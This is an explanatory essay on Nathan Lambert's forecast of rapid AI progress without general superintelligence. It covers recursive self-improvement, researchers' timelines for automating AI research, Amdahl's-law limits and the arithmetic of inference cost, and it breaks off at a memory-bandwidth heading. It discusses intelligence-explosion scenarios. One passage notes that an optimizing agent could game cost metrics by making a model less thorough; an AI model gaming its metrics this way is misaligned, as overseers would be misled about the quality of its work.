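# Nathan Lambert's forecast of rapid AI progress without general superintelligence

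## What Lambert forecast in October 2026

Nathan Lambert is an AI researcher who trains language models and writes about them in the newsletter Interconnects. He published his forecast there on 9 October in the essay *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026). He expects AI systems to become better than any human at the engineering behind AI models within a few years, and the models to get much cheaper to run as a result. He doubts that this will make the models different in kind. Top researchers in the industry have told him that AI will be better than them at their own jobs in the same few years. The essay dissents from their view, though Lambert agrees with them about much of what happens next.

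Lambert's specialty is post-training, the work that turns a raw model into a useful one. He is executive director of Trillium Labs, a non-profit for the open science of frontier AI, and previously led post-training for the Olmo models at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). He campaigns for open models, which anyone can download and adapt. He discloses paid advisory work for Mercor and Arcee AI in Interconnects' *Breaking down the latest AI news with real-world frontier model experience*. He has experience training models, but he acknowledges that he does not see the internal results of OpenAI or Anthropic.

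### How developers build and run a model

Developers build a large language model in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest, a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a vast collection of text and other data. Its error falls predictably as the developer adds computing power, data and network size, a pattern researchers call scaling laws, but each further improvement takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took. Post-training follows, and much of it is now reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and the training process strengthens the behavior that scored well. A set of such tasks with its grader is called an RL environment.

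RL is easiest on verifiable tasks, where a computer can check the result with little compute. For example, a proof checker can verify a proof, and tests can check a program. Nobody has a comparable check for whether a research question is worth two years of work, and much of Lambert's argument depends on that difference.

Inference is the running of a finished model, and inference-time compute is the computing power it uses. With more of it, a model can reason for longer, or more copies of the model can work on one problem. The copies usually work as agents, which means that each runs inside a program that lets it use tools over many steps. Codex and Claude Code are such programs, and Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes how they break a large project into tasks that a model can handle. A company can therefore get better results from the same model by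 spending more on inference.

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is hard to define. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who suggested in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would set off an "explosion" of intelligence. Lambert discussed that history in *State of play of AI progress*, his reply on Interconnects to the scenario *AI 2027*. In March 2026, in *Lossy self-improvement*, also on Interconnects, he broke RSI into three conditions: the loop has to be closed, so that models keep producing better models; it has to amplify itself, so that each generation brings a bigger improvement than the last; and it has to keep running without friction that slows progress.

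Other people use the term for something much weaker. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, uses RSI to mean AI systems helping to train their successors. By that definition, RSI has already begun, and Lambert agrees that models now help make the next ones. But he denies that the process will meet his three conditions. He calls it "lossy" self-improvement because more and more of the effort is wasted as a lab adds compute and agents.

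### From faster engineering to an era of research

In the October essay, Lambert says he had often heard top researchers say that AI would soon be better than them at their job, and he doubted it without quite knowing why. He came to think they say this because they are watching the engineering speed up. A large training run spreads one model over thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. Someone has to divide the work among them, keep data moving between them and recover when part of the system fails. Lambert fully agrees that models will be "superhuman distributed GPU engineers in a few years". But he writes that easier experiments "will not make our models dramatically different in nature".

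This is a guess about what other people are thinking, and even if it's right, it doesn't show that they are mistaken. A researcher could be impressed by the engineering and also have good reasons to expect that research judgement (the ability to choose the right question and experiment) will follow.

If engineering stops being the bottleneck, ideas matter more. Lambert credits Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), with having seen this early. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, Sutskever called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said that research was now returning, "just with big computers". He said companies loved the pretraining recipe because more data and compute reliably gave a better model, which made it a low-risk investment. But the data is finite, and he did not believe that another hundredfold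 increase in scale would transform everything. He also did not think that researchers need the largest computer in the world to prove a new idea. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that helped start the deep-learning boom in 2012, ran on two GPUs. No experiment in the 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used more than 64 GPUs.

Lambert reaches the same conclusion as Sutskever for a different reason: he argues that coding agents have made execution much easier, whereas Sutskever argued that the old approach was reaching its limits. In Lambert's account, AI was mostly a research endeavour before deep learning. The field then came to judge its best people by their ability to implement ideas and scale them up on complex infrastructure. He thinks it is now moving back towards a time when a good idea can be worth much more than good execution.

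Sutskever drew a far more ambitious conclusion from all this, one that challenges Lambert's forecast. Sutskever thinks that present models generalize dramatically worse than people do, and that a principle of learning that would fix this can be found. If today's models are one idea away from something different in nature, and agents make ideas much easier to test, that idea could turn up sooner. Lambert had partly answered this three weeks before the October essay, in *Where I stand on RSI* (2026). There he accepts that the cycle of designing and testing experiments will soon run ten times faster, "but not hypothesis generation and intuition building". However, researchers build their intuition partly by running experiments and being surprised, so ten times as many experiments ought to help somewhat.

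Lambert writes that some call the coming acceleration "RSI", but he prefers a more grounded name, "parallelized, AI-assisted language modeling". This name describes people building language models with many AI helpers working at once, and it doesn't imply a takeoff.

He adds that much of the near-term progress will come from using more inference-time compute with existing tools, and less from a leap in the models' research ability. Patel's *Noam Brown* (2026), an interview with the OpenAI researcher, showed him how large this effect could be, since the leading labs can put thousands of agents on any important problem that they can measure. He warns against mistaking this effect for RSI. A lab that gets more done by running ten times as many agents is progressing by spending more, and it can continue only while its budget grows. Lambert doubts that the labs can keep giving a constant share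 of their growing compute to internal research, particularly as they prepare to go public and investors examine their accounts more closely.

The rest of the free text is mostly about consequences. Training speed and cost per answer are easy to measure, so agents can work on them directly, and the savings should compound. Lambert expects total demand for models to rise as they become cheaper to use, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox. In biology and chemistry, he expects models to find many connections between small fields whose specialists rarely talk to one another. He leaves open whether this will lead to cures for most cancers or only speed up what science was already doing.

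The paywall begins just after he turns to the RL environments that labs buy, many of which he considers poor but "clearly fixable". Near the top, he promised to explain why engineering will accelerate and to say something about what the acceleration "won't quite fix", but the free half is nearly all about the acceleration. The September and March essays are the better source for the reasons behind the "not" in the title.

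### What can be checked, and when

Lambert scatters his predictions through the essay and attaches different degrees of confidence to them.

| Forecast | When | How Lambert qualifies it |
|---|---|---|
| AI is superhuman at distributed GPU engineering | "A few years" from October 2026 | He "fully" agrees with those who expect it |
| Agents help optimize the whole training and inference process, and inference gets very close to the limit of the hardware | A few years | Further gains need chips and models designed together, which takes longer |
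| AI automates pretraining research | Two to three years, so late 2028 to late 2029 | At least architecture and data selection, for the current class of models; this "feels reasonable" |
| The effective cost of model intelligence falls near-exponentially | "The coming years" | Potentially faster than recent trends |
| No economically valuable superhuman traits outside mathematics and coding | No date | A possibility he allows for |

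The pretraining forecast is the most useful of these because it has a number and a scope. Architecture is the layout of the network, and data selection is the choice of what the network learns from. In late 2029 it should be possible to ask the labs whether people still make those choices. The forecast covers only the "current class of models", so it excludes the invention of whatever replaces that class. The cost forecast is looser than it sounds, because any steady percentage fall per year is exponential and even a modest decline would satisfy it.

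The last row is easy to misquote as an unconditional forecast. Lambert writes that faster engineering will be a huge help in spreading AI through the economy "even if" valuable superhuman abilities stay confined to mathematics and coding, but he doesn't say how likely he thinks that limit is. A few paragraphs later, he calls the models superhuman at searching scientific literature and connecting what they find. An unconditional forecast of the limit would therefore contradict his essay, unless the literature skill turns out to be worth little money.

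In the free half, Lambert neither defines the "general superintelligence" of his title nor says how long the world will go without it. One definition comes from Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), a debate Lambert discusses in his September essay. In his summary, the threshold is AI that surpasses top human experts across all computer-based work, including projects that last several years. Two of the guests, John Schulman and Charlie O'Neill, put this between three and ten years away.

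Lambert gave no date of his own for superintelligence, but in September he quoted a forecast by the AI researcher Richard Ngo and said it aligns closely with his own view. Ngo expects no superintelligence within the next eight years, or until about 2034, but he expects change so fast that the people who predicted superintelligence will seem to have been right.

### Why he expects friction

*Where I stand on RSI* restates three reasons that Lambert had set out at length in March. First, the research that AI can automate is too narrow to speed up progress massively, because scaling laws make each further gain exponentially more expensive. Second, running agents in parallel brings diminishing returns. Third, resources and company politics are a major factor in building a strong model, and AI can do much less about them. Lambert writes that a "foundational, imagination-based" AI breakthrough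 would change his mind, and he would then expect something less predictable and perhaps unstable. Without such a breakthrough, he sees RSI as closer to a tool for keeping progress going while costs climb.

Lambert uses "too narrow" to mean that agents are good at improving a single number. They can already lower a model's prediction error on test data, but people don't always find a more accurate model more useful. He argues that the best researchers make many ideas work together across many measures at once. He estimates that more than 90% of the challenge in post-training is gaining the last 1 to 3% of performance without making the model worse elsewhere. In late October, he wrote about benchmarks in *Interconnects*: "Hill-climbing is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard."

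Lambert also cites AutoML, software that searched automatically for better network designs and settings, as a precedent. It caused great excitement during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, but never changed his job. This is fairly weak evidence, because AutoML tools couldn't read a paper or write a program, and he concedes that language models will do more than AutoML did.

For the point about parallel agents he borrows Amdahl's law from computer architecture. Let *p* be the share of a job that workers can do side by side and *n* the number of workers. The whole job then speeds up by a factor of

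1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*)

If 90% of the work can run in parallel, ten agents finish it about 5.3 times faster than one, and a thousand finish it about 9.9 times faster. No number of agents can make it ten times faster, because the other 10% still takes as long as before. In Lambert's account, the part that can't run in parallel is the intuition of the best few researchers and the time that experiments need. He asks the reader to imagine one researcher with three or four agents, which is a large gain, and then with thirty or forty, which only some people can use well. Hardly anyone could come up with 300 tasks for agents every day.

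But *p* can change. If it rises from 90% to 99%, the maximum speed-up rises from ten times to a hundred. If models learn to choose tasks as well as carry them out, the limit on how many tasks a person can invent no longer matters. Lambert expects the models to reach the same limit "soon enough", because copies of similar models tend to come up with similar solutions. He may be right, but that is a claim about how models behave, which Amdahl's law can't settle. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) models the speed-up of research in any field as depending on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. Lambert is already willing to grant enormous productivity. He disagrees with people who expect an explosion mostly about the share and the bottlenecks.

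Lambert seems to have given resources more weight over the year. In March he said that the politics of who gets compute "isn't a substantial friction", though one that would never go away; in September he called resources and politics a major factor. He argued in March that local optimizations of the kind AI then made used less than $1 million a day, and that no company is likely to set aside billions of dollars of computing for AI systems to run experiments from end to end by themselves. Of his three reasons, this one depends most on choice, because a company that became convinced the loop worked could decide to pay for it.

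Lambert suspects that most of the alarm at the labs comes from working beside thousands of agents in a San Francisco culture that amplifies any worry about AI, but he can't rule out a frightening unpublished result. Three days after the September essay, in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness* (2026), he asked JS Denain, who leads the insights team at the research group Epoch AI, about this possibility. Denain did not think the labs were seeing anything specific that outsiders couldn't, though he acknowledged that internal measures, such as gains in pretraining efficiency, could give an early warning.

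The test Lambert sets for himself is hard to apply in practice, because the breakthroughs that would change his mind would probably happen inside companies with good commercial reasons to keep quiet about them. It is also hard to say in advance which breakthroughs would count, though the March essay offers some examples, such as continual learning, in which a model goes on learning after its training ends.

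### Three claims that travel together

People who argue about RSI often slide between three claims, which the writer Dan Williams separates in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026). The first is that AI will automate most of the work of building AI within a few years, and that the resulting loop will dramatically speed up progress. The second is that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. The third is that such systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive, unlike electricity, which took decades.

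Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* defines a system that could replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company, and treats whether such a system would set off an explosion as a separate, disputed question. Lambert doesn't forecast full replacement. He accepts that AI will automate the engineering and at least part of pretraining research, and he gives a date for the latter. In March he described these as two eras. In the first, AI takes over the infrastructure, and in the second it also runs minor experiments and chooses settings and architectures. He wrote that a third era, in which models make novel discoveries, "doesn't have a simple scale to jump to". His dated forecasts from October all fall within the first two. He is clearly sceptical that automation will bring such a speed-up, and expects progress to look more linear than exponential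 in hindsight.

Another reason Lambert doubts general superintelligence is that AI ability is jagged. Models can be far above human level at one task and below it at another that looks similar. Because their strengths and weaknesses differ so much from ours, he argues, they will take over roles such as "remote worker" or "AI researcher" gradually rather than on a particular day, and there will always be a long tail of things they do badly.

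Read strictly, this definition makes general superintelligence almost unreachable, since an AI that fell short at even one kind of computer work wouldn't qualify. If an AI beat the experts at 95% of such work, Lambert would still be right that it wasn't general, even though his opponents had been right about nearly everything they care about. In March he thought models could still pass a common test for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is to serve as a drop-in replacement for most remote workers.

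Despite the October title, Lambert expects AI to transform society, though he leaves the pace open. In the March essay he predicts "momentous, socially destabilizing changes" within a few years. He thinks capable models that keep getting cheaper would be enough to cause them, without an intelligence explosion or a superintelligence. He does not accept the inference from today's agents and security incidents to human extinction, which "feels very religious" to him.

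Williams thinks that the arguments of careful sceptics show, at most, that believers in superintelligence are wrong about speed and scale, and that the strongest of these arguments aren't objections to the direction. This fits Lambert's three reasons well, since narrow automation, crowded agents and scarce money would all slow a loop down but don't determine where it ends up. Lambert came closest to describing a ceiling in March, when he said that models "will saturate on research" because the space to search is too wide, but he didn't say at what level.

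## Why AI researchers expect to be surpassed at their own jobs

Lambert doesn't name the top researchers who told him that AI would soon be better than them at their jobs. But in a podcast that Patel published on 11 September 2026, three AI researchers gave dates for much the same thing. Lambert wrote that he strongly agreed with them for the first hour or so. He summarized their common ground as the view that current techniques work on problems people know how to state, but in most fields don't generalize to harder, unknown ones. Then the guests gave their timelines, and a week later he still hadn't decided what to make of them.

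John Schulman co-founded OpenAI and led the work on training from human feedback behind ChatGPT. He is now chief scientist of Thinking Machines. Beren Millidge is chief technology officer of Zyphra, which develops open models, and Charlie O'Neill is head of model training at Baseten. All three are friends of Patel, who picked people at fairly open companies because they could speak on the record.

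### The three timelines

Patel asked about three thresholds. A drop-in remote worker is an AI that could join a company like a remote employee and do ordinary white-collar work over a month.

| Threshold | Schulman | Millidge | O'Neill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop-in remote worker | About 1 year for an "okay" version, with uneven abilities | About 3 years for full generality; 80–90% of the work sooner | About 1 year if programs can reach the workplace tools directly; about 2 if the AI has to use a browser |
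| Tenfold productivity gain for AI researchers | About 2 years | Finds 2 years plausible; gives no date of his own | 5–10 years |
| AI better than top experts at all computer work, including projects lasting years | 3–4 years | About 5 years in the areas labs focus on; possibly longer for literally everything | 5–10 years |

Lambert had GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, write the list behind these figures, and a model can get such details wrong. However, Zhang Yaqi's article on the debate for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?"), gives matching dates. Zhang writes in the introduction that all three found a tenfold gain within two years quite credible, but later gives O'Neill's estimate as five to ten years. The introduction therefore makes them seem to agree about their own profession, which is where they disagree most.

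O'Neill forecasts about a year for ordinary office work and at least five years for a tenfold speed-up of his own work. He sees himself as the bottleneck because he has to absorb the results so far and decide which experiment to run next. His last two ranges are the same because he treats automating AI research as more or less equivalent to superintelligence. He does so because so many tasks require learning on the job and combining a lot of context, and current systems are weak at both.

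Schulman expects AI to surpass people at AI research earlier than at many other kinds of work. According to Zhang, he calls the field relatively easy for AI because it involves so much code and mathematics. He thinks fields that need spatial or physical understanding may take longer. Millidge expects a long tail of subjects that AI could learn in principle but that nobody has spent the computing power to train it on. On his view, a few such subjects could be enough to keep AI short of general superintelligence for years.

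### Judgement and the choice of goals

Patel had opened the debate by asking what the most likely technical reason would be if superintelligences were not widespread by 2036.

Schulman's answer is close to Lambert's view. A new model comes out, people are amazed and call it AGI, and after about a month of use it starts to feel dumb. He thinks this cycle may repeat more often than people expect, because researchers keep getting stuck where the model has poor judgement or can't check its own work. A model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make its user a hundred times more productive.

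Millidge described a world in which AI is extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or training environment, but a persistent gap remains between those tasks and real work. He considers this unlikely because he already sees RL generalize in practice. O'Neill wondered how far today's recipe, a transformer plus RL, is from the best learner that could run on a chip. Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, took many separate inventions to sustain. Language models have progressed similarly, with RL arriving as pretraining ran into diminishing returns. If further progress needs another invention of that size, O'Neill isn't sure that any number of copies of today's models would find it.

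Patel answered with an analogy to chess. The ratings of chess programs have climbed steadily since the 1980s, but human experts went abruptly from always winning to never winning as the programs crossed the human range. Millidge agreed that it would be surprising if AI's research ability levelled off just short of the human range, and he thought drastic regulation was more likely than any technical obstacle to lead to an ordinary 2036. The analogy works well if research ability is roughly one skill, but Lambert thinks it is a bundle of skills at very different levels. In that case, AI would overtake people at each skill at a different time, and there might be no sudden reversal.

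O'Neill then made a distinction important to Lambert's forecast, between research that optimizes an objective someone has already specified and research that produces new paradigms, where nobody can specify the objective in advance. His example of the second kind is the origin of GPT. DeepMind had been trying to solve intelligence through games, but Alec Radford, a researcher at OpenAI, had a network predict the next token of a huge body of text. O'Neill regards that as a leap of human intuition that no optimization process would have produced.

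Schulman, who was at OpenAI in its early days, remembers a reasonable argument there that turned out to be wrong. People said that the interesting parts of language account for such a tiny share of the prediction error that noise would drown them out, so a model trained only to predict text would never learn them. Schulman added that the most important advances have often been kinds of generalization that nobody had reason to expect.

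This story can support either side. If experienced researchers couldn't predict which objective would work, perhaps an AI needs less foresight than O'Neill supposes, and could succeed by running small tests of many ideas that experts would dismiss. But someone still had to decide that next-token prediction was worth a serious attempt and recognize what the early results meant. A system that searched widely but couldn't recognize important results would produce many results without being able to pick out the ones that mattered.

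Millidge thinks the main difficulty of RSI is that a self-driving loop has to propose a goal, pursue it, judge the result and propose another, for a long time, without going wrong. He suspects that this kind of autonomy may be hard for AI because it comes so naturally to people. Schulman thinks that deciding what we want will be the last part left to humans. He said post-training teams are large because people must judge how a model should behave in countless situations. This is a different sort of limit, because even a researcher who is better than any human still needs to find out what the client wants. People could therefore keep this role while AI takes over the research.

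### Learning on the job

The other recurring doubt is about memory. A researcher two years into a project is valuable largely because of what they have learned in that time, but a model's weights normally stay fixed after training.

Developers do have partial substitutes. O'Neill described how Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, updates its Composer model. Every five hours, Cursor tests a new version on an internal benchmark, releases it if it has improved and discards it if not. This approach runs into problems on a smaller scale, when a developer makes frequent small updates for a single company or task. After hundreds of updates that train the model to imitate examples or another model's outputs, it begins to lose general abilities it learned earlier, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Reinforcement learning changes the weights much less, so it preserves those abilities better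 but can add only a little new knowledge.

Millidge thinks there is a basic tension between a network's ability to learn new things and its ability to retain old ones. Progress flattens out if a lab trains the same base model indefinitely, which is why labs eventually start again with a new one. The three expect this cycle to shorten from a new model every three months to one every week, then every day and finally every hour, at which point they would consider continual learning solved.

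The guests disagree with Lambert less on this point than the dates suggest. Continual learning is one of the breakthroughs he said would change his mind, and they think faster retraining may achieve it gradually, without a single brilliant idea. If they are right, the warning sign he is watching for could be more frequent model releases.

### What laboratory staff say

Three friends of a podcaster are too few to represent AI researchers. Asking more researchers the same question would give better evidence, but most existing surveys come from Anthropic and cover slightly different things.

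In February 2026, Anthropic assessed how far its model Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. The model scored near the top of most of the company's tests of autonomy, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. It asked them whether the model could become a "drop-in L4", a replacement for an entry-level researcher, within three months and with modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the job. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment by an organization that evaluates AI models, covers this evidence.

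The question is usefully concrete, and the company's conclusion doesn't suggest that its staff overrated their own product. But only 16 people were asked, and all of them work for the company whose product they were judging. The conclusion also covers only a junior post over the next three months, so it is weak evidence about senior researchers over the next three years.

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers. They estimated that they used Claude in 60% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive. Their most common uses were fixing errors in code and finding their way around the codebase. Respondents to the questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, also had to recall what percentage of their work had involved AI a year earlier and choose from bands 20 points wide, so the estimate of growth over time is fairly coarse and depends on memory.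 The pattern of use fits Lambert's belief that the speedup people at the labs have noticed is in engineering. The survey predates the agents of 2026, which do much more than fix errors.

In October, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #191* (2026), an issue of his weekly newsletter, that 58% of Anthropic's staff expect Claude to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2027. He gives neither the question's wording nor the number of respondents, and making one great discovery is different from doing a job well every week. None of these surveys included the question of when AI will be better than the respondents at their whole job, which Lambert's acquaintances kept answering unprompted.

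### Lambert's two explanations

Lambert explains the researchers' confidence in two ways. In October he wrote that they see models getting dramatically better at infrastructure engineering and extrapolate that trend to the rest of their job. In September he had put more weight on culture. He wrote that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were already very anxious about AI a year earlier, before agents found a large market at the start of 2026, and that working alongside thousands of fairly productive agents now makes them more anxious. He recalls the loud safety debates of 2023 and 2024, which cast doubt on the future of open models, and says the main risks did not arrive when predicted.

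All three guests in Patel's debate discuss the difference between engineering and research judgement at length, which suggests they aren't simply extrapolating from engineering. Schulman comes closest to Lambert's description. He expects AI research to be automated early because so much of it is code and mathematics, but he also says poor judgement is what holds the models back now. O'Neill makes nearly the same distinction as Lambert and so predicts later dates. Millidge relies on the generalization he sees from RL, which is a claim about learning and has little to do with GPUs.

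The cultural explanation is harder to test. None of the three works at OpenAI or Anthropic, where Lambert thinks the anxiety is concentrated, yet two of them expect AI to outdo top experts at most or all computer work within about five years. But they all know Patel, and people who talk often tend to converge in their views. Expectations also moved sharply in November, after METR published its findings on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz describes several prominent forecasters shortening their timelines in response, and complains that many of them were only catching up with what the labs had been saying for months. They were reacting to specific evidence, which suggests that mood isn't the whole explanation. But because they were all reacting to the same report, their revised forecasts don't independently confirm it.

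The origin of a belief doesn't tell us whether it is true. Someone could explain Lambert's doubts just as easily by his work outside the leading labs and his campaigning for open models, which safety fears threaten, but his doubts might still be correct. His argument about what a researcher does all day is a better reason to take them seriously.

### The slow part of the job

Lambert says that much of science consists of communicating with colleagues and agreeing on standards. He agrees that experiments could run ten times faster, but not that hypotheses or intuition would come faster. He expects understanding to become the main bottleneck, because people will get only marginally better at it however good their tools are.

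He had made a related point a year earlier in Interconnects' *Thoughts on The Curve* (2025), written after a conference on the future of AI. He described science as a social marketplace of ideas, where researchers have to convince colleagues that an idea is right and that they should help pursue it. In his view, AI will let everyone produce better evidence, so no one will gain much power relative to their rivals. Lambert expected models to be good at merging ideas from two existing fields but "awful" at the most idolized kind of science, in which someone immersed in the state of the art has a brilliant insight.

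How much this slows things down depends on how a researcher's time is divided. If a researcher spends half of a 40-hour week on experiments and AI makes that half ten times faster, those 20 hours shrink to two. The other 20 stay the same, so the week's work takes 22 hours and the researcher is 1.8 times faster. If experiments take up 90% of the week, 36 hours shrink to 3.6, the week's work takes 7.6 hours, and the researcher is 5.3 times faster. This is Amdahl's law again, with the speed-up of the experiments in place of the number of agents.

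The same calculation shows how strong Schulman's forecast is. A tenfold gain means doing a week's work in four hours. A researcher who still spends more than four hours on that work thinking, reading and arguing with colleagues can't achieve that, even if experiments are instantaneous. So anyone who expects a tenfold gain in two years must also expect AI to take over or speed up much of the thinking. Millidge assumes this in his qualified support for the date, because he imagines an AI that can run one experiment after another and learn from the results.

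The calculation also assumes that the mix of work stays the same, and it probably won't. If experiments take little effort to run, trying all ten variants of an idea may be quicker than thinking hard about which one to try. That would replace some of the slow work with fast work, making the overall speedup larger than the formula predicts. O'Neill's worry suggests a smaller gain, because somebody has to read and make sense of ten sets of results.

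The share of the work left to humans could also shrink. AI might become able to form hypotheses and develop understanding. Persuasion takes up so much time partly because researchers are separate people with their own ideas. If agents did most of a lab's work, only whoever controls the computers would need persuading. These changes would undercut much of Lambert's argument about the researcher's day, but not his argument about resources.

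Patel (2026) gives this reply in full in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. After watching AI advance in fields with checkable answers, especially mathematics, he now expects it to match the best humans at AI research within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects it to equal the best experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027. Paul Christiano, who co-invented training from human feedback, says in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) that he also expects AI to begin automating AI research within a year or two.

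Patel still has some of his old reservations. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) notes that he has argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive, and he thinks it naive to look at GPT-6 and wonder why it hasn't automated all white-collar work. His new forecast therefore depends on AI research being unusually easy to automate, which Schulman believes and O'Neill denies.

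People outside the industry are similarly split. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Los Angeles Times in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that researchers have for years used models in supporting roles to build the next generation. He said attempts to have AI improve AI systems had brought minor gains without big creative leaps. In the same article, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, said AI companies are now much closer to such leaps.

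Lambert also argued in 2025 that to automate someone's job, AI has to outcompete that person working with the same AI. This is a demanding test, so a job's survival is a poor guide to the speed of progress. Researchers who improved on the AI's unaided work by just 1% would keep their jobs, even though research would be moving at almost the pace of full automation.

### Track records

Neither side can prove its case about 2030, so past forecasts are some evidence, and Lambert's own have changed. In April 2025, in his Interconnects reply to *AI 2027*, he argued that some factors would slow an intelligence explosion, and he still holds that view. In October 2025 he added dates. He thought AI could replace the research engineer, who implements an idea and compares it with existing methods, in three to seven years, or between late 2028 and late 2032. Tools would automate 80 to 90% of that engineer's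 work within one to three years. He did not think AI would fully automate the researcher in the next five to ten years.

A year later, Lambert found it reasonable that AI would automate pretraining research, at least in architecture and data selection, by late 2028 or 2029. Researchers as well as engineers make those choices, and the date falls early in the range he had given for engineers alone. The two forecasts are consistent because the newer one covers only part of the job. But within a year he had moved towards earlier automation, and he may do so again.

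He also predicted in 2025 that growing complexity would slow progress, since models now depend on tools, serving systems and products as well as their weights. A reader commented on the essay that AI good at tedious engineering should be able to handle that complexity, and that the bottleneck would then move to ideas and computing power. Lambert's October 2026 essay is much closer to the reader's position than to his earlier one.

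Lambert says less about how sure he is than some other forecasters do. In 2025 he was "confident in a singularity not happening", and in September 2026 he stressed how uncertain he was, but he gave no number either time. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, so a person can expect a long wait and still think there is a one in five chance of a very short one. It isn't clear from Lambert's title whether he would agree.

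Richard Ngo, whose position Lambert says is close to his own, thinks believers in short timelines will be "directionally correct" but "factually wrong". He means that they will be directionally correct compared with almost everyone outside the AI safety community, assuming there is no extensive pause. He spoke up because he thought the rush towards "singularity soon" was getting out of hand. His claim that the believers are directionally correct is very hard to refute, since almost any rapid progress would support it. His claim that they are factually wrong can be tested in about 2034. If Ngo is right, O'Neill's range of 2031 to 2036 could also be right, but Schulman's forecast of three to four years would be wrong.

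Mowshowitz, however, warns in *AI #194* (2026) against treating an uneventful 2027 as proof that those who feared otherwise were foolish, because even a well-calibrated forecaster sees half of all events arrive later than the median estimate. He compares them to Nate Silver, who gave Donald Trump a real chance in 2016 when others put Hillary Clinton at 99%. If Clinton had won, Silver would, in his view, have deserved to lose only a little credibility. Schulman's forecast for his own profession, that AI researchers will be getting ten times as much done by September 2028, can be checked well before the one for superintelligence.

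## GPU engineering and the falling cost of running models

GPU engineering is the best-supported part of Lambert's forecast, because agents already do some of this work and most of it can be graded by timing the code.

### What a distributed GPU engineer does

A GPU runs small programs called kernels, each of which does one piece of a model's arithmetic, such as multiplying two matrices. A good kernel fetches data before the chip needs it. It also combines several steps into one, so the chip doesn't have to write intermediate results to memory and read them back.

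The largest models don't fit on one chip, so the engineer also has to split them up. Several chips can share the arithmetic of one layer, or each can hold different layers and pass its results to the next. Groups of chips can also hold copies of the same model and train on different data. Large training runs combine these methods, but every split makes chips exchange data, and they sit idle while they wait for it. Memory is also limited, so a chip can either store the intermediate results it will need later in a training step or discard them and calculate them again, which saves memory but takes longer.

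Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *ATTUNE* how engineers search for a good combination of these settings. The engineers launch a run on many machines, look for the bottleneck, adjust the settings and try again, often over days. The result seldom carries over to another model or cluster, so most teams repeat the search for their own jobs.

This kind of search suits agents because they get clear feedback after every attempt and a wrong guess wastes little compute. Lambert points to training speed, in tokens per second per GPU, and, for inference, to tokens per prompt, operations per token and cost per answer. A computer can measure all of these quickly. Fan and colleagues, who work at Amazon, score each setting on their public test recipes after only 14 training steps. By default, they count a gain only if it exceeds 3%, because speed varies that much between identical runs.

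Some of these numbers are safer to optimize than others. A faster kernel should give the same output as the old one apart from rounding, so a test can compare the two. But an agent could reduce tokens per prompt by making the model less thorough, or operations per token by making it less capable. Someone then has to decide whether the answers are still good enough, which is much harder to automate.

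### What an answer costs

One formula connects these quantities:

cost per answer = tokens × operations per token ÷ (peak chip speed × utilization) × price of chip time

The tokens include any reasoning the model writes before its answer. Utilization is the share of the chip's peak arithmetic speed that goes into useful work.

A model that uses 100 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training) per token performs about 200 billion operations for each token, so a 10,000-token answer takes about 2 quadrillion operations. NVIDIA's H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, or about one quadrillion, at 16-bit precision, according to SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*. At 40% utilization, the answer takes about five seconds. If chip time costs $3.60 an hour, or a tenth of a cent per second, the answer costs about half a cent.

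| Change | Chip time | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point, 40% utilization | 5 seconds | 0.50 cents |
| 80% utilization | 2.5 seconds | 0.25 cents |
| 100% utilization, the most possible | 2 seconds | 0.20 cents |
| 80% utilization, with half the tokens and half the operations per token | 0.625 seconds | 0.06 cents |

Doubling utilization halves the cost, but utilization that has reached 80% can't be doubled again. Three successive savings of 20% also roughly halve the cost, leaving 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, of the original. Lambert writes that companies have recently cut the cost of serving a model by some 10 to 30% after announcing its price.

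The last row of the table shows that savings compound because the factors multiply, and that utilization is the only factor with a fixed maximum. Better chips can keep raising peak speed or lowering the price of chip time, and researchers can keep looking for models that do the same work with less computation.

### Memory bandwidth

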